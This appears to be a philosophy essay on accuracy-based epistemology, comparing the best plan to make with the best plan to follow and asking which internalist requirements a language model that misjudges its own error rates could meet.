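The best plan to carry out is not always the best plan to make. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (Schoenfield 2015) gives the example of a holiday on the moon, which might be better than any other holiday. But someone who plans one will probably spend the week petitioning NASA, so she would do better to plan a trip to Paris. It can even make sense to plan something one would prefer not to do. For example, a person who always runs half an hour late and wants to leave at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10:00.

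For plans about belief, Schoenfield identifies the best plan to follow by imagining a perfectly rational agent who knows nothing yet about the world and is programming a robot. Given the robot's evidence, the program fully determines its credences, and the agent chooses the program with the highest expected accuracy. To find the best plan to make, the agent instead considers what credences someone would end up with after making each plan, including when that person tries to follow the plan and fails.

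The difference matters most for higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone is responding to their evidence. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, adapts a case from Adam Elga. Aisha is flying a plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials, gauges and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but working out which one takes complicated reasoning. She concludes that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she realises that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do this kind of reasoning at this altitude get it right only half the time.

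Some philosophers, who defend a view called steadfastness, think Aisha should keep her credence at 0.99 because facts about the state of her mind have no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Calibrationists think her credence should drop to 0.5 because she can no longer rationally trust her calculation. They think this even if she is not hypoxic and her reasoning is flawless, so they cannot object to steadfastness by saying that she is unable to do the sum.

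The dispute is easier to see with the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy as the square of the distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). If Aisha succeeds in giving a credence of 0.99 to whichever answer her instruments support, her expected inaccuracy is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.0099, which is close to the perfect score of 0. But if she is likely to be hypoxic, planning to do this will probably lead her to give 0.99 to whichever answer she *judges* the instruments to support. Her judgment is right only half the time, so her expected inaccuracy is 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99², or 0.4901.

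| Credence planned for the answer the instruments support | Expected inaccuracy of conforming to the plan | Expected inaccuracy of making the plan when judgment is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.4901 |
| 0.7 | 0.094 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Steadfastness would therefore be the best of these plans if someone were sure to follow it, but it is the worst one to make. The same method applies to less serious impairments. If a pilot's judgment is right with probability *r* and she plans to give credence *x* to whatever she judges, her expected inaccuracy is *r*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *r*)*x*². This is lowest when *x* = *r*, so a pilot who is right 80 per cent of the time should plan on 0.8. Schoenfield proves the result for every "strictly proper" accuracy measure, including the Brier score. A measure is strictly proper if, whenever expected accuracy is calculated from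 a coherent set of credences, that set scores higher than any other particular set.

The proof assumes that hypoxia does not affect the pilot's ability to calibrate, and that a pilot who plans to be steadfast will go on trusting her own judgment. She might instead think that she has no idea what the instruments support and fall back on 0.5. Schoenfield says the two plans would then have the same result. Which plan is better to make therefore depends on a prediction about the planner's psychology, just as Implementation does.

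One uncomfortable consequence is that a calibrating pilot has to turn back, even though she would rather be guided by the credences her instruments actually support, if she could tell what they were. A standard objection to judging beliefs by their results also applies. Suppose your evidence plainly entails *p*, but God will make all your other beliefs true if you believe not-*p*. Planning to believe not-*p* might then be the best plan to make, although the belief would surely be irrational. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* leaves this objection open, as a problem for accuracy-based epistemology in general, and ends by suggesting that "rational" may be ambiguous between the two kinds of best plan.

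### Steel, White and Topey on expecting to fail

Steel (2018), in *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It*, reaches a similar view by considering disagreement between equally competent people. Conciliationists hold that each person should move towards the other's opinion. Their opponents argue that further evidence should also count. Steel replies that people can anticipate that trying to respond to this evidence will lower their expected accuracy, so they should not try.

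A similar question comes up about action, when people predict their own failings and plan around them. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends such predictions on the ground that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves, which includes taking account of how they are likely to go wrong. Planning this way can still look evasive, since someone who treats her lateness as a fact to work around may seem to have stopped holding herself responsible for being on time. White allows that this objection has some truth in it, so he counts only some ways of planning around a failure as responsible.

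Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, objects that Schoenfield and Steel misidentify where they disagree with their opponents. He is responding to their use of the distinction against Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who argued in 2006 that conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy of any rule for updating one's credences. Greaves and Wallace compared only rules that are *available* to the agent. Without this restriction, the rule with the highest expected accuracy would be to be certain of every truth, which nobody can follow because it requires information they don't have. Topey counts a rule as available if the agent can reasonably be sure that she will conform to it if she commits to it. Choosing which rules to compare therefore already takes into account the possibility that she will fail to conform.

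Topey argues that for an available rule, planning to conform and conforming have the same expected accuracy, since the agent expects to succeed. Suppose instead that a rule is too ambitious to be available, and the agent is 70 per cent sure that if she tried to follow it she would end up following rule A, and 30 per cent sure that she would end up following rule B. Topey treats this as a single rule that leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3. She can conform to that mixture by trying to follow the ambitious rule, so the mixture is itself available, and the best available rule already beats it. Looking for the best plan to make instead of the best plan to follow therefore never changes which rule is best, given the same assumptions about the agent's abilities. Topey thinks the real disagreement is about how far to idealise the agent. Greaves and Wallace have in mind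 an agent who has no cognitive limitations and is certain that she has none, and such an agent could never get evidence that she was about to fail.

One step in this argument is questionable. The person who is always late can leave at 10:30 only by planning to leave at 10:00, because if she planned to leave at 10:30 she would leave at 11:00. Topey therefore has to count planning to leave at 10:00 as a way of committing herself to leaving at 10:30. If committing oneself just means planning, leaving at 10:30 is not available to her in his sense, even though the best plan she could make would result in her leaving then.

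Even if Topey is right, his argument doesn't affect the Revere case or Endorsement, because both concern planners who know they may not do what they plan. But it does show that one cannot justify a less demanding standard for a limited thinker merely by talking about making plans instead of following them. One also has to say which of the thinker's limitations the standard should take into account. For a learned system, that limitation is ignorance of its own dispositions.

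### A system that plans by source and responds to style

Schoenfield does not discuss learned systems, so applying her premises to one is an inference. In a hypothetical case, a language model can make plans in the relevant sense, and it plans to believe what reliable sources say. It then reads a set of search results. Because of its training, however, its credence in a claim rises when the claim is in technical language or appears near the start of the text, regardless of the source's reliability. The model is also opaque to itself, so it is unaware that it responds this way.

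The model certainly conforms to some plan. In principle, one could write the plan down by listing the credences the model would adopt for every possible input, or the probabilities of its adopting them if chance plays a part. It is less clear whether this is an *internalist* plan. If the model has an internal state that represents a passage as technical, and this state raises its credence, the plan's condition is a mental state of the kind Schoenfield has in mind. If the passage's style changes the credence without the model representing the style, the condition may not be mental, and Implementation may be false of the model.

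Even if the condition is mental, opacity still causes trouble, because Implementation can mean two things. It can mean that there is a particular plan that the model should expect to conform to, or only that the model should expect to conform to some plan or other. Similarly, someone may know that one of a hundred ticket holders will win a raffle without expecting any particular person to win. An opaque system may be sure that it will conform to some internalist plan but have no idea which. It then cannot apply Endorsement, because it cannot say whether it expects good results from a plan it cannot identify, and so it cannot tell whether its plan to believe reliable sources is acceptable.

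The model might instead have a definite expectation that is wrong. If it has learned from human writing how people explain their beliefs, it may expect to believe a claim when the source *appears* reliable. It may also think, with good reason, that this would work well, and so approve its plan. It has not violated Endorsement, which concerns the plan one expects to conform to, whether or not one actually conforms to it. It is like Schoenfield's Martians, who explain their beliefs by a theory that leaves out what really produces them. Schoenfield sees nothing wrong with the Martians planning on the basis of that theory, since every planner has to use the psychological beliefs she has. By the same reasoning, the model would be blameless. But it would have assessed a plan it was never going to carry out, so we could not tell from its approval how accurate its beliefs will be.

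As with Schafer's constraint, the verdict depends on whether a planner's reasonable expectations matter or only what she will actually do. Schoenfield's wording suggests that expectations matter, and an internalist should probably agree. On that reading, a misinformed system can meet the standard even when its beliefs are badly wrong. Internalists already say the same of the demon's victim, although the victim is deceived about the world and this system is mistaken about itself.

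### Whether a rough estimate is enough

A defender of the model could reply that the model does not need to know which plan it will conform to. In discussing the best plan to make, *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* similarly says that working out how accurate a planner's credences are likely to be requires only a probability for each set of credences she might end up with. Topey's mixture of rules leads to the same conclusion, since an agent who is unsure whether she will follow A or B can average their expected accuracies.

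Suppose the model plans to believe reliable sources. It is 70 per cent sure that it will respond to sources, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.10, and 30 per cent sure that it will respond to style, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.30. The plan's expected inaccuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.16. This is better than giving every claim a credence of 0.5, which guarantees an inaccuracy of 0.25. The model could also judge the plan by its record, without a list of candidate plans, if its developers told it that nine in ten of the claims it accepts under this plan turn out to be true.

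This reply refutes the claim that opacity always prevents a system from assessing its plans. The system needs evidence about its results, and it can have that evidence without understanding how it produces them. But a record of past results is a poor guide when circumstances change. If Revere's friends had known only that his signals had always been right, the news about decoys would have given them no particular reason to worry. It worried them because they knew that he judged by appearances. Similarly, if unreliable websites start to use technical language, a model can see that its plan is in danger if it knows that it responds to style, but not if it knows only its past success rate.

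If the model makes the estimate itself, it relies on the dispositions it is trying to assess. For example, a system that gives too much credence to technical language may put too much trust in a technical account of its own reliability. If developers supply the estimate, they have done most of the assessing. Schoenfield's argument does not rule this out, and Revere's friends assess his plan for him. But an internalist will insist that the evidence has to become part of the system's own perspective before it can affect what the system ought to believe.

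A second reply is that humans, too, are often wrong about what influences their beliefs. To that extent the argument applies to them as well, so it cannot show that learned systems are a special case. Still, Hancock's friends could answer him at once, because everyone knows that people act on how things look to them. That knowledge is very rough, but Revere could assess his plan without being able to say which shapes or movements would make the British appear to be coming by sea.

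The comparison suggests a more charitable description of the model. Technical language may make a source appear reliable to it, as it does to many human readers. The model would then be right that it believes whatever appears reliable, and would only be unaware of what makes sources appear that way. It could assess its plan as Revere's friends assessed his, by asking how often such appearances are misleading. Things would be worse if the model represented a source as unreliable and still gave its claims more credence when they were in technical language. Its everyday account of itself would then be false, and estimating how often appearances mislead would not help. Human beings have tested their account of themselves by predicting one another's behaviour every day, but experiments are needed to find out whether that account is also true of a system trained on their writing.

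## Calculating the best plan for a system that misreads its situation

The pilot Aisha had to allow for only one kind of mistake, so it was enough to know how often her judgment was right. A system that reads sources can make different kinds of mistakes at different rates. For example, it might often mistake an unreliable website for a reliable one but rarely do the opposite. Finding the best plan for such a system requires a more general method, which builds on a result about thinkers who make no such mistakes.

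### When the evidence divides the possibilities cleanly

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's credences. In symbols, the rule for learning E is

new cr(H) = cr(H and E) / cr(E).

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, illustrate it with a parent whose daughter naps on about half of all afternoons and is crankier in the evening if she hasn't. They give no exact rates. Suppose she is cranky on 20 per cent of evenings when she has napped and 80 per cent of evenings when she hasn't. The parent will soon find out whether the daughter napped, and is planning what to believe about the evening at that point.

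The best rule to follow is to be certain of whatever is true, which would give an inaccuracy of 0. But a parent who planned to follow it could only guess. She would be certain of a cranky evening after no nap and of a pleasant one after a nap, and she would be wrong a fifth of the time, so her expected inaccuracy would be 0.2. If she planned to conditionalize, her credence in a cranky evening would be 0.8 after no nap and 0.2 after a nap, and her expected inaccuracy would be 0.16. If she planned to keep her credence at 0.5 whatever happened, her expected inaccuracy would be 0.25.

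Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved the general result. It applies when the things a thinker might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out to be true, and when her new credences can depend only on which one it is. Among the rules that meet this condition, conditionalization has the lowest expected inaccuracy on every strictly proper measure. With the Brier score, this is because a credence has the lowest expected inaccuracy when it matches the probability, which is also why a pilot who is right 80 per cent of the time should plan on 0.8.

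This justification is weaker than the usual one for the laws of probability. Briggs and Pettigrew (2020), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that for any credences that break those laws, some alternative is more accurate however the world turns out. Greaves and Wallace show only that a thinker should *expect* to do better by conditionalizing, and she calculates that expectation from her existing credences. If the parent is wrong about how naps affect her daughter, conditionalizing will still look best to her.

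### When it does not

In another of Isaacs and Russell's cases, taken from Timothy Williamson, someone glances at an unmarked clock face whose single pointer can be in any of twelve positions. She can tell where the pointer is to within one position. If it is at 3, it seems natural to describe her evidence as "2, 3 or 4", and if it is at 4, as "3, 4 or 5". These overlap, so they don't form a partition, and she can't tell from her evidence what her evidence is.

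Schoenfield showed in 2017 that in such cases it is better to conditionalize on the proposition that one *has* one's evidence than on the evidence itself. But this person would get the evidence "2, 3 or 4" only from a pointer at 3, so under this rule she should be certain that the pointer is at 3. This is again the rule of believing the truth, which she cannot carry out.

It doesn't help to consider only the rules she can be sure of following. She might do what a rule prescribes for position 3 when the position is actually 2 or 4, so a rule she is sure to follow must prescribe the same credences for all three. Repeating this step from position to position, as in Williamson's argument about feeling cold, shows that the rule must prescribe the same credences all the way round the dial, so she would learn nothing from looking.

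Isaacs and Russell therefore put no restriction on which plans a thinker may consider. They score each plan by the credences she would probably end up with if she made it. For this they need P(*s*), the probability that her situation is *s*, and an error model *e*(*t*|*s*), the probability that she takes it to be *t* when it is in fact *s*. A plan lists the credences to adopt in each situation, and she adopts the ones listed for the situation she takes herself to be in. The best credence in *s* to list for situation *t* is

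P(*s*)*e*(*t*|*s*) / Σ P(*s*′)*e*(*t*|*s*′),

where the sum runs over every possible situation *s*′. In words, this is the share of the occasions on which she takes her situation to be *t* when it is really *s*. The proof uses Greaves and Wallace's theorem. Real situations and apparent ones may be mixed up in any number of ways, but on each occasion she takes her situation to be exactly one thing, so these readings do form a partition.

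For the clock, suppose that she is equally likely to read the pointer correctly, one position too low or one too high. The formula then gives a credence of 1/3 to the position she reads and to each of its neighbours. Using the Brier score summed over all twelve positions, this plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.92 for keeping her original credences and 1.33 for planning to be certain of the true position. Here the best plan is to conditionalize on "2, 3 or 4" when the pointer is at 3, so the ordinary idea of fitting belief to evidence is right, at least as a plan.

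It does not always turn out to be right. Suppose you are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognise your friend. If it is a stranger, you can't tell, and half the time you respond just as you would to your friend. You can't detect the difference by introspection either, because your feeling of uncertainty is as hard to identify as the person. There are three possibilities:

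- It is your friend, and you take it to be your friend (probability 1/2).
- It is a stranger, and you take it to be your friend (1/4).
- It is a stranger, and you take it to be a stranger (1/4).

Many philosophers would say that seeing your friend gives you conclusive evidence that it is your friend, whereas seeing a stranger leaves the question open. The matching plan is to be certain that it is your friend if it is, and to keep your credence at 0.5 if it is a stranger. The expected inaccuracy of this plan is 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.25, or 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 you would get by keeping your credence at 0.5 in both cases. The best plan is to have credence 2/3 if it is your friend and 0 if it is a stranger. Its expected inaccuracy is 1/2 × (1/3)² + 1/4 × (2/3)² + 1/4 × 0, or about 0.167.

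So the best plan is to be certain when your evidence seems weaker and doubtful when it seems conclusive. It also raises your credence from 1/2 to 2/3 without making you certain of anything new, which conditionalization never does. Isaacs and Russell prove that the best plan is to conditionalize on the true member of a partition only if two conditions hold. The thinker must never mistake a situation for one in a different member, and the probability of each reading must be the same in every situation within a member. They doubt that these conditions usually hold and conclude that evidence, where it appears at all, is an output of the calculation rather than an input to it.

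### What a false self-model costs

The same method can quantify a system's ignorance of its own errors. In an invented example, a language model reads web sources, half of which are reliable. It judges 95 per cent of the reliable sources to be reliable, but also 40 per cent of the unreliable ones, perhaps because it responds to technical language. It must form a credence that a given source is reliable.

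Out of every 1,000 sources, the model correctly reads 475 as reliable and wrongly reads 200 as reliable. It correctly reads 300 as unreliable and wrongly reads 25 as unreliable. When it reads a source as reliable, the best credence is therefore 475/675, or 0.704. When it reads a source as unreliable, the best credence is 25/325, or 0.077. The expected inaccuracy of this plan is

0.475 × (1 − 0.704)² + 0.2 × 0.704² + 0.025 × (1 − 0.077)² + 0.3 × 0.077² = 0.164.

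Now suppose that the model makes exactly the same mistakes but believes that it misreads only 5 per cent of unreliable sources. The formula then tells it to plan on 0.475/(0.475 + 0.025), or 0.95, for sources it reads as reliable and 0.05 for the rest. Its real error rates have not changed, so its expected inaccuracy is

0.475 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.025 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.205.

| Plan | Credence when it reads "reliable" | Credence when it reads "unreliable" | Expected inaccuracy |
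|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, given its real error rates | 0.704 | 0.077 | 0.164 |
| Plan that looks best if it thinks 40% is 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| Certainty in whatever it reads | 1 | 0 | 0.225 |
| No update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model receives the same sources and misreads them equally often in both cases, so its false self-model accounts for the whole 0.041 difference between 0.164 and 0.205. Most of the harm comes from the 200 unreliable sources in every 1,000 that it trusts almost completely.

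The loss of accuracy depends on how wrong the model is about its own error rate. If it still believes that it misreads 5 per cent of unreliable sources when the true rate is *u*, its expected inaccuracy is 0.025 + 0.45*u*. This reaches 0.25 at *u* = 0.5, and above that rate the model would do better to ignore its readings altogether. With an accurate self-model, the readings would still be worth using, since the best plan at *u* = 0.5 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.187. Too little confidence also increases inaccuracy. A model that misreads 5 per cent of unreliable sources but believes the figure is 40 per cent has an expected inaccuracy of 0.078, when it could achieve 0.0475.

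The model cannot discover any of this by evaluating its own plan. Isaacs and Russell calculate expected inaccuracy from the thinker's own credences, including her credences about her mistakes. If a model's credences put its accuracy at 95 per cent for sources of either kind, then by those credences its plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.0475, less than a quarter of the true figure, and every other plan has a higher one. The plan passes Schoenfield's Endorsement test. We can calculate the true figure only because we stipulated the real error rates. For an actual system, someone would have to measure those rates, or the system would need a monitor to track them.

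Knowing for certain how it had read a source would not help the model either. The best plan amounts to conditionalizing on "I have read this source as reliable", and the misinformed model could do the same. It would still arrive at 0.95, because it is wrong about how its readings relate to the sources. So a system can't avoid the loss just by being aware of its current states, because the loss also depends on what it believes about its dispositions.

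### Where the error model breaks down

The formula does not require a thinker to actually guess. Isaacs and Russell say that one can treat the guess as only an aid to calculation, so the method could apply to a language model with no internal state that amounts to taking a source to be reliable. The formula does require that the thinker always end up with credences she planned for some situation, even if it is the wrong one, and that her error rates be the same whichever plan she makes.

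Isaacs and Russell describe someone who fails the first requirement. His younger brother is one of two finalists in a music competition and hopes to go to a conservatory that admits about 90 per cent of applicants like him who win such competitions and about 10 per cent of those who don't. On hearing that his brother has won, he should have a credence of 0.9 that his brother will get in. But he is too involved to adopt that credence. He becomes certain that his brother will get in if he aims for 0.8 or more, and certain that his brother won't if he aims for 0.2 or less. If he aims for anything in between, he ends up at 0.5.

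His best plan depends on the measure of inaccuracy. On the Brier score, aiming high after a win has an expected inaccuracy of 0.1, against 0.25 for staying in the middle, so he should aim high. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper measure, assigns infinite inaccuracy to certainty in a falsehood, so he should stay at 0.5 whatever he hears. In the earlier cases all strictly proper measures gave the same best plan, so nobody had to choose between them.

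Some language models may be more like the brother than like the person in the café. If the invented model rounded its credences as he does, it could not hold 0.704. Its best plan on the Brier score would leave it with a credence of 0.5 for sources it reads as reliable and 0 for the others. The expected inaccuracy would be 0.194, and even perfect knowledge of its error rates would not lower that to 0.164. The second requirement could also fail, because an instruction to distrust unreliable websites might make a model examine sources more carefully, which would change the error rates used to choose the plan.

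For such cases Isaacs and Russell drop the error model and ask directly what credences each plan would produce. A plan then matters only for the dispositions it brings about, which may be very different from what it prescribes. They conclude that updating becomes "a question of robot design", where the task is to find which combination of the available parts makes the best believing machine. Unlike the robot in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, which carried out its program perfectly, theirs has known faults.

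This description fits learned systems almost literally, but it adds a second point of view, the designer's. In Isaacs and Russell's cases, the designer and the robot are the same person, who knows her faults. The developers of a language model may know its error rates when the model has no information about them, and they could train it to hold a credence of 0.704 without giving it access to the reason. It would then have the credences that the best plan prescribes. Whether those credences are rational depends on whose perspective counts, an old question that calculating inaccuracy cannot settle.

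### Shaky hands and plans one need not carry out

Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, reaches similar advice from a dispute about evidence. In his terms, internalists think that a person's evidence always establishes what that person's total evidence is, and externalists deny it. This dispute is narrower than the one about rational belief in general. He argues that externalists should give up conditionalization because it would let them deceive themselves on purpose.

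In an example from Bernhard Salow, you would like to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/3. You ask a confidant who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The confidant must then show you an empty cup, but never cup 2. If you learn only that the ball is not under cup 1, conditionalizing on that raises your credence that it is under cup 2, and so that you are popular, to 1/2. Learning only that it is not under cup 3 has the same effect. You can therefore be sure in advance that you will become more confident, and by repeating the trick you can reach 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. You would avoid this if you also conditionalized on the fact that the confidant had *shown* you cup 1, but on the externalist view your evidence may not include that.

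Gallow's alternative allows for updates that go wrong. He compares the thinker to someone in a room with a screen and four numbered buttons in a circle. The screen shows a number, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button sets her credences, which are displayed outside the room, where she cannot see them. Her hands shake, so she presses the right button 80 per cent of the time and each of its neighbours 10 per cent. If all four numbers are equally likely, button 2 should set her credence that the screen showed 2 to 0.8, and her credences that it showed 1 and 3 to 0.1 each. Isaacs and Russell's formula gives the same answer.

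Unlike their model, Gallow's also covers the thinker's credences about her own updates. After pressing button 2, she should have a credence of only 0.66 that she pressed button 2. The best credences for her therefore include considerable doubt about what her credences are. She is partly opaque to herself and allows for it accurately, whereas the model in the source example is also opaque to itself but allows for it incorrectly.

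Isaacs and Russell note that in Gallow's framework, which assesses what he calls learning dispositions, a thinker goes wrong only by updating correctly on the wrong evidence. The oboist's brother makes a different kind of mistake. Gallow also takes as given which propositions a thinker might receive as evidence, while Isaacs and Russell do not.

Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, defends conditionalization for externalists by asking when a thinker must carry out her plans. Suppose a poker player rightly plans to raise if she has the best hand. The next card gives her the best hand, but from what she can see, she seems to be losing. Nobody would say that she must raise. She has to carry out a plan only if she has learned that its condition holds and has learned nothing else that bears on the plan.

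Zendejas Medina uses this principle, plan coherence, against Schoenfield's 2017 rule. Under that rule, a thinker should respond to the fact that she *has* evidence E, but if she can't tell from her evidence what it is, she hasn't learned that fact. She has learned only E, so she is bound only by her best plan for E, which Zendejas Medina proves is to conditionalize on E. In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis agrees that the usual argument against externalists relies on assumptions they reject, but argues that they must still choose between conditionalization and maximising expected accuracy.

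Zendejas Medina sees his rule and Gallow's as answers to different questions. His own concerns ideal rationality, which allows for a thinker's lack of information but not for her cognitive limits, while Gallow's allows for both. The source example involves both. The model's tendency to misread sources is a cognitive limit, but its ignorance of how often it does so is a lack of information, and even an ideal standard has to cover what someone who lacks that information should believe. Under conditionalization, the credence should be 0.95.

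### A good disposition and a bad plan

All of these proposals assume that a good way of updating is one that it would be good to plan to follow. Horowitz, who separates plans from dispositions, denies this. Her argument starts from the observation that people ordinarily judge a plan in advance, from the planner's own point of view, and by the results they can expect if the planner carries it out.

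Suppose Horowitz is choosing a pet for her son from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander, and you are planning what to believe about the pet's colour if you learn that it is a salamander. You will carry out the plan only if you learn this, so you should ask how likely the pet is to be red given that you *learn* it is a salamander. This is already Schoenfield's rule rather than conditionalization. You will also have carried out the plan only if you come to hold the belief it prescribes, so you should take that into account.

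Usually this makes no difference. But suppose that Horowitz wants you to be right and can choose the pet to match your belief. If you believe it is red, she will buy the red salamander, and if you have no opinion, she will toss a coin. Planning on a credence of 0.5 guarantees an inaccuracy of 0.25, while planning to be certain that the pet is red guarantees an inaccuracy of 0. The second plan looks better in advance, yet someone who learned only that the pet was a salamander and became certain that it was red would seem irrational. Schoenfield's approach, which judges plans by what happens when people *attempt* them, leads away from conditionalization in the other direction, towards rules such as suspending judgment at high altitude. Horowitz adds that *Bayes Is Back* (2025), by Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang, gives a more complicated argument that people should sometimes prefer not to conditionalize.

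Her own solution is to defend conditionalization as a disposition. Connie and Donnie both think that if the pet is a lizard, it is almost certainly green. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green and Donnie that it is blue. Connie's disposition is better because it fits what she already thought. Super-Connie is disposed to use everything a planner could foresee about the circumstances of her belief. She would be more accurate than Connie, but we don't expect people to respond to more than they have learned. An observer can judge dispositions by this standard without asking how the thinker would have seen them beforehand.

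Horowitz sees a conflict here between conditionalization and the kind of internalism on which rationality is mainly something a thinker should be able to endorse in advance. Defenders of either view have reason to worry about the other. Schafer and Schoenfield both rely on a similar idea about endorsement when they connect rationality with planning.

They could reply that the conflict arises only in unusual cases. Nothing like the salamander problem arises in the source example, because a system's trust in a source does not make the source reliable. But the problem does arise for beliefs about one's own beliefs, since a plan for what to believe changes the facts those beliefs are about. Isaacs and Russell leave such beliefs out of their model for this reason. They mention that it might even seem worth giving a little credence to 2 + 2 = 5, because one could then be certain, and right, that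 somebody gives it a little credence. A system that has to form beliefs about its own dispositions cannot avoid these cases.

Judging dispositions from outside would not automatically expose a false self-model either. The misinformed model has a credence of 0.95 that a source is reliable, conditional on having read the source as reliable, and it adopts that credence when it reads a source that way. This is a good disposition by the standard Horowitz applies to Connie. An observer could fault it only by checking whether the model's initial credences were accurate, which Horowitz's standard does not require.

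## Which internalist requirements an opaque system can meet

A false self-model makes a system less accurate, but inaccuracy alone does not make a belief irrational by internalist standards. Much depends on what a thinker needs access to. Suppose a language model reads a notice from the city council saying that a bridge is closed, and comes to believe that the bridge is closed. It might have access to any of these:

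- its ground, which is what the notice says
- the fact that the ground supports the belief, since councils rarely announce closures that don't happen
- the disposition that took it from the ground to the belief, which could be a tendency to believe official notices or a tendency to believe anything in official-sounding prose

A system that is opaque to itself cannot accurately identify the disposition. It may still be able to quote the notice and explain why the notice is good evidence.

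Standard definitions of internalism include little about dispositions. In one of the definitions that Feldman and Conee collect, Robert Audi defines internalism as the view that justification is grounded in what introspection or reflection can reach, which most naturally covers grounds. In another, Alvin Plantinga defines it as the view that a believer has special access to the properties that give a belief its warrant. Those properties could include support as well, since a ground that supported nothing would give no warrant. Neither definition requires a thinker to know what tendency led her from ground to belief, unless that tendency is part of what justifies the belief.

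William Alston required access only to grounds. A thinker must be able to find her ground by reflection, but the reliable connection with the world that makes it a good ground may be hidden from her. Smithies, in *Why Justification Matters*, uses one of Alston's own observations to argue that this position is unstable. Someone who could always tell what experiences she was having, but not which beliefs they justified, could not use her experiences to regulate her beliefs. Likewise, a model that could quote the notice but not tell whether it counted for or against the closure would be poorly placed to correct itself.

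That reasoning doesn't extend to dispositions. If the model can tell that the notice supports its belief, it can check the belief against the notice, whatever disposition first produced the belief. The check will rely on a further disposition, but requiring access to that one too would lead to an infinite regress.

### Two regresses

Lewis Carroll published the classic version of this problem in 1895. His tortoise accepts *p* and accepts that if *p* then *q*, but will not accept *q* until Achilles writes down a further premise: if *p*, and if *p* then *q*, then *q*. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise linking all three to *q*. If a thinker needed a justified belief about each rule before using it, she could never draw a conclusion.

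Pollock (1987), in *Epistemic Norms*, makes a similar point about norms for belief. If a person had to consult a norm before concluding that something is red because it looks red, she would first need to be justified in believing that the norm was one of hers and that the thing looked red to her. For that, she would have to consult other norms. Some steps require a further premise. The axiom of choice entails Zorn's lemma, but the two seem to be about different things, and someone who had never heard of the entailment could not justifiably believe the lemma because of the axiom. But a thinker must be able to take other steps, such as Achilles's, without a further premise.

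Paul Boghossian holds that in inferring, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. "Taking" can't mean adding a premise, since that would restart Carroll's regress. Even this condition is mainly about support. The model could take the notice to support its belief without knowing that it is inclined to trust official prose. But its actual disposition determines whether it draws the conclusion *because* it takes the notice as support, so an opaque model could fail the condition without being able to find out.

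Michael Bergmann has turned a second regress into a dilemma for access internalism. As Smithies presents it, access internalism is attractive because of a worry about hunches. If a thinker is not aware of anything that supports her belief, then from her perspective it is no better than a hunch, and if it is true, that is an accident. To remove the worry, she must be aware of something *as* contributing to her belief's justification. If this awareness is a justified belief, it requires another such belief, and so on, as in Wedgwood's regress, and no finite thinker could have them all. If internalists require less, they avoid the regress but no longer answer the worry, because when a thinker is aware of her ground but not of its relevance, her belief is still no better than a hunch from her perspective.

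Smithies replies by distinguishing having justification to believe something from believing it. On his view, a person has justification to believe *p* only if she also has justification to believe that she has it. This requirement also leads to a regress, but a harmless one, since she need not form any of the further beliefs. In the same way, someone who understands arithmetic has justification to believe of each whole number that there is a larger one, though she will never think about most of them. It is less clear that the reply also answers the worry about hunches, because a justification she has never considered doesn't change how things seem to her. Smithies answers that his view doesn't depend on that worry, since he derives the view from the role of justification in critical reflection.

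Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) argues that forgotten evidence is another problem for access requirements. In his example, Sally read in a newspaper's science section that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Her belief seems justified, even though she can no longer access the evidence that justified it. Goldman concludes that justification can depend on a past that is no longer internal to the thinker.

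Training text shapes a language model's weights, but the model usually cannot look up the passages that led it to believe something. *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating* (Keeling 2022) considers a similar human case, in which Lizzy has forgotten the argument that once convinced her of a philosophical claim. Keeling says the argument is no longer Lizzy's reason. If she now has a reason, it is probably that she remembers the claim to be true, or remembers that there was good evidence for it. An internalist could apply this to a model only if something in the model functions as such a memory, for instance a state that distinguishes claims it has learned from claims that merely sound plausible.

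### Mentalism and ideal reflection

Mentalism is the easiest requirement for an opaque system to meet because it requires no access, and it can even favour opacity. Suppose two models both give too much credence to official prose, but only one has learned that it does. Pollock points out that a person who learns that colour vision is unreliable in dim light gains a reason not to trust it there. Similarly, the better-informed model has a reason to doubt many of its beliefs, while the opaque model has none because it has never received any evidence of its bias. A mentalist may have to say that the opaque model's beliefs are more rational, although the two models are equally inaccurate. This result is uncomfortable, but it also holds for people who have never had any evidence of their own prejudices.

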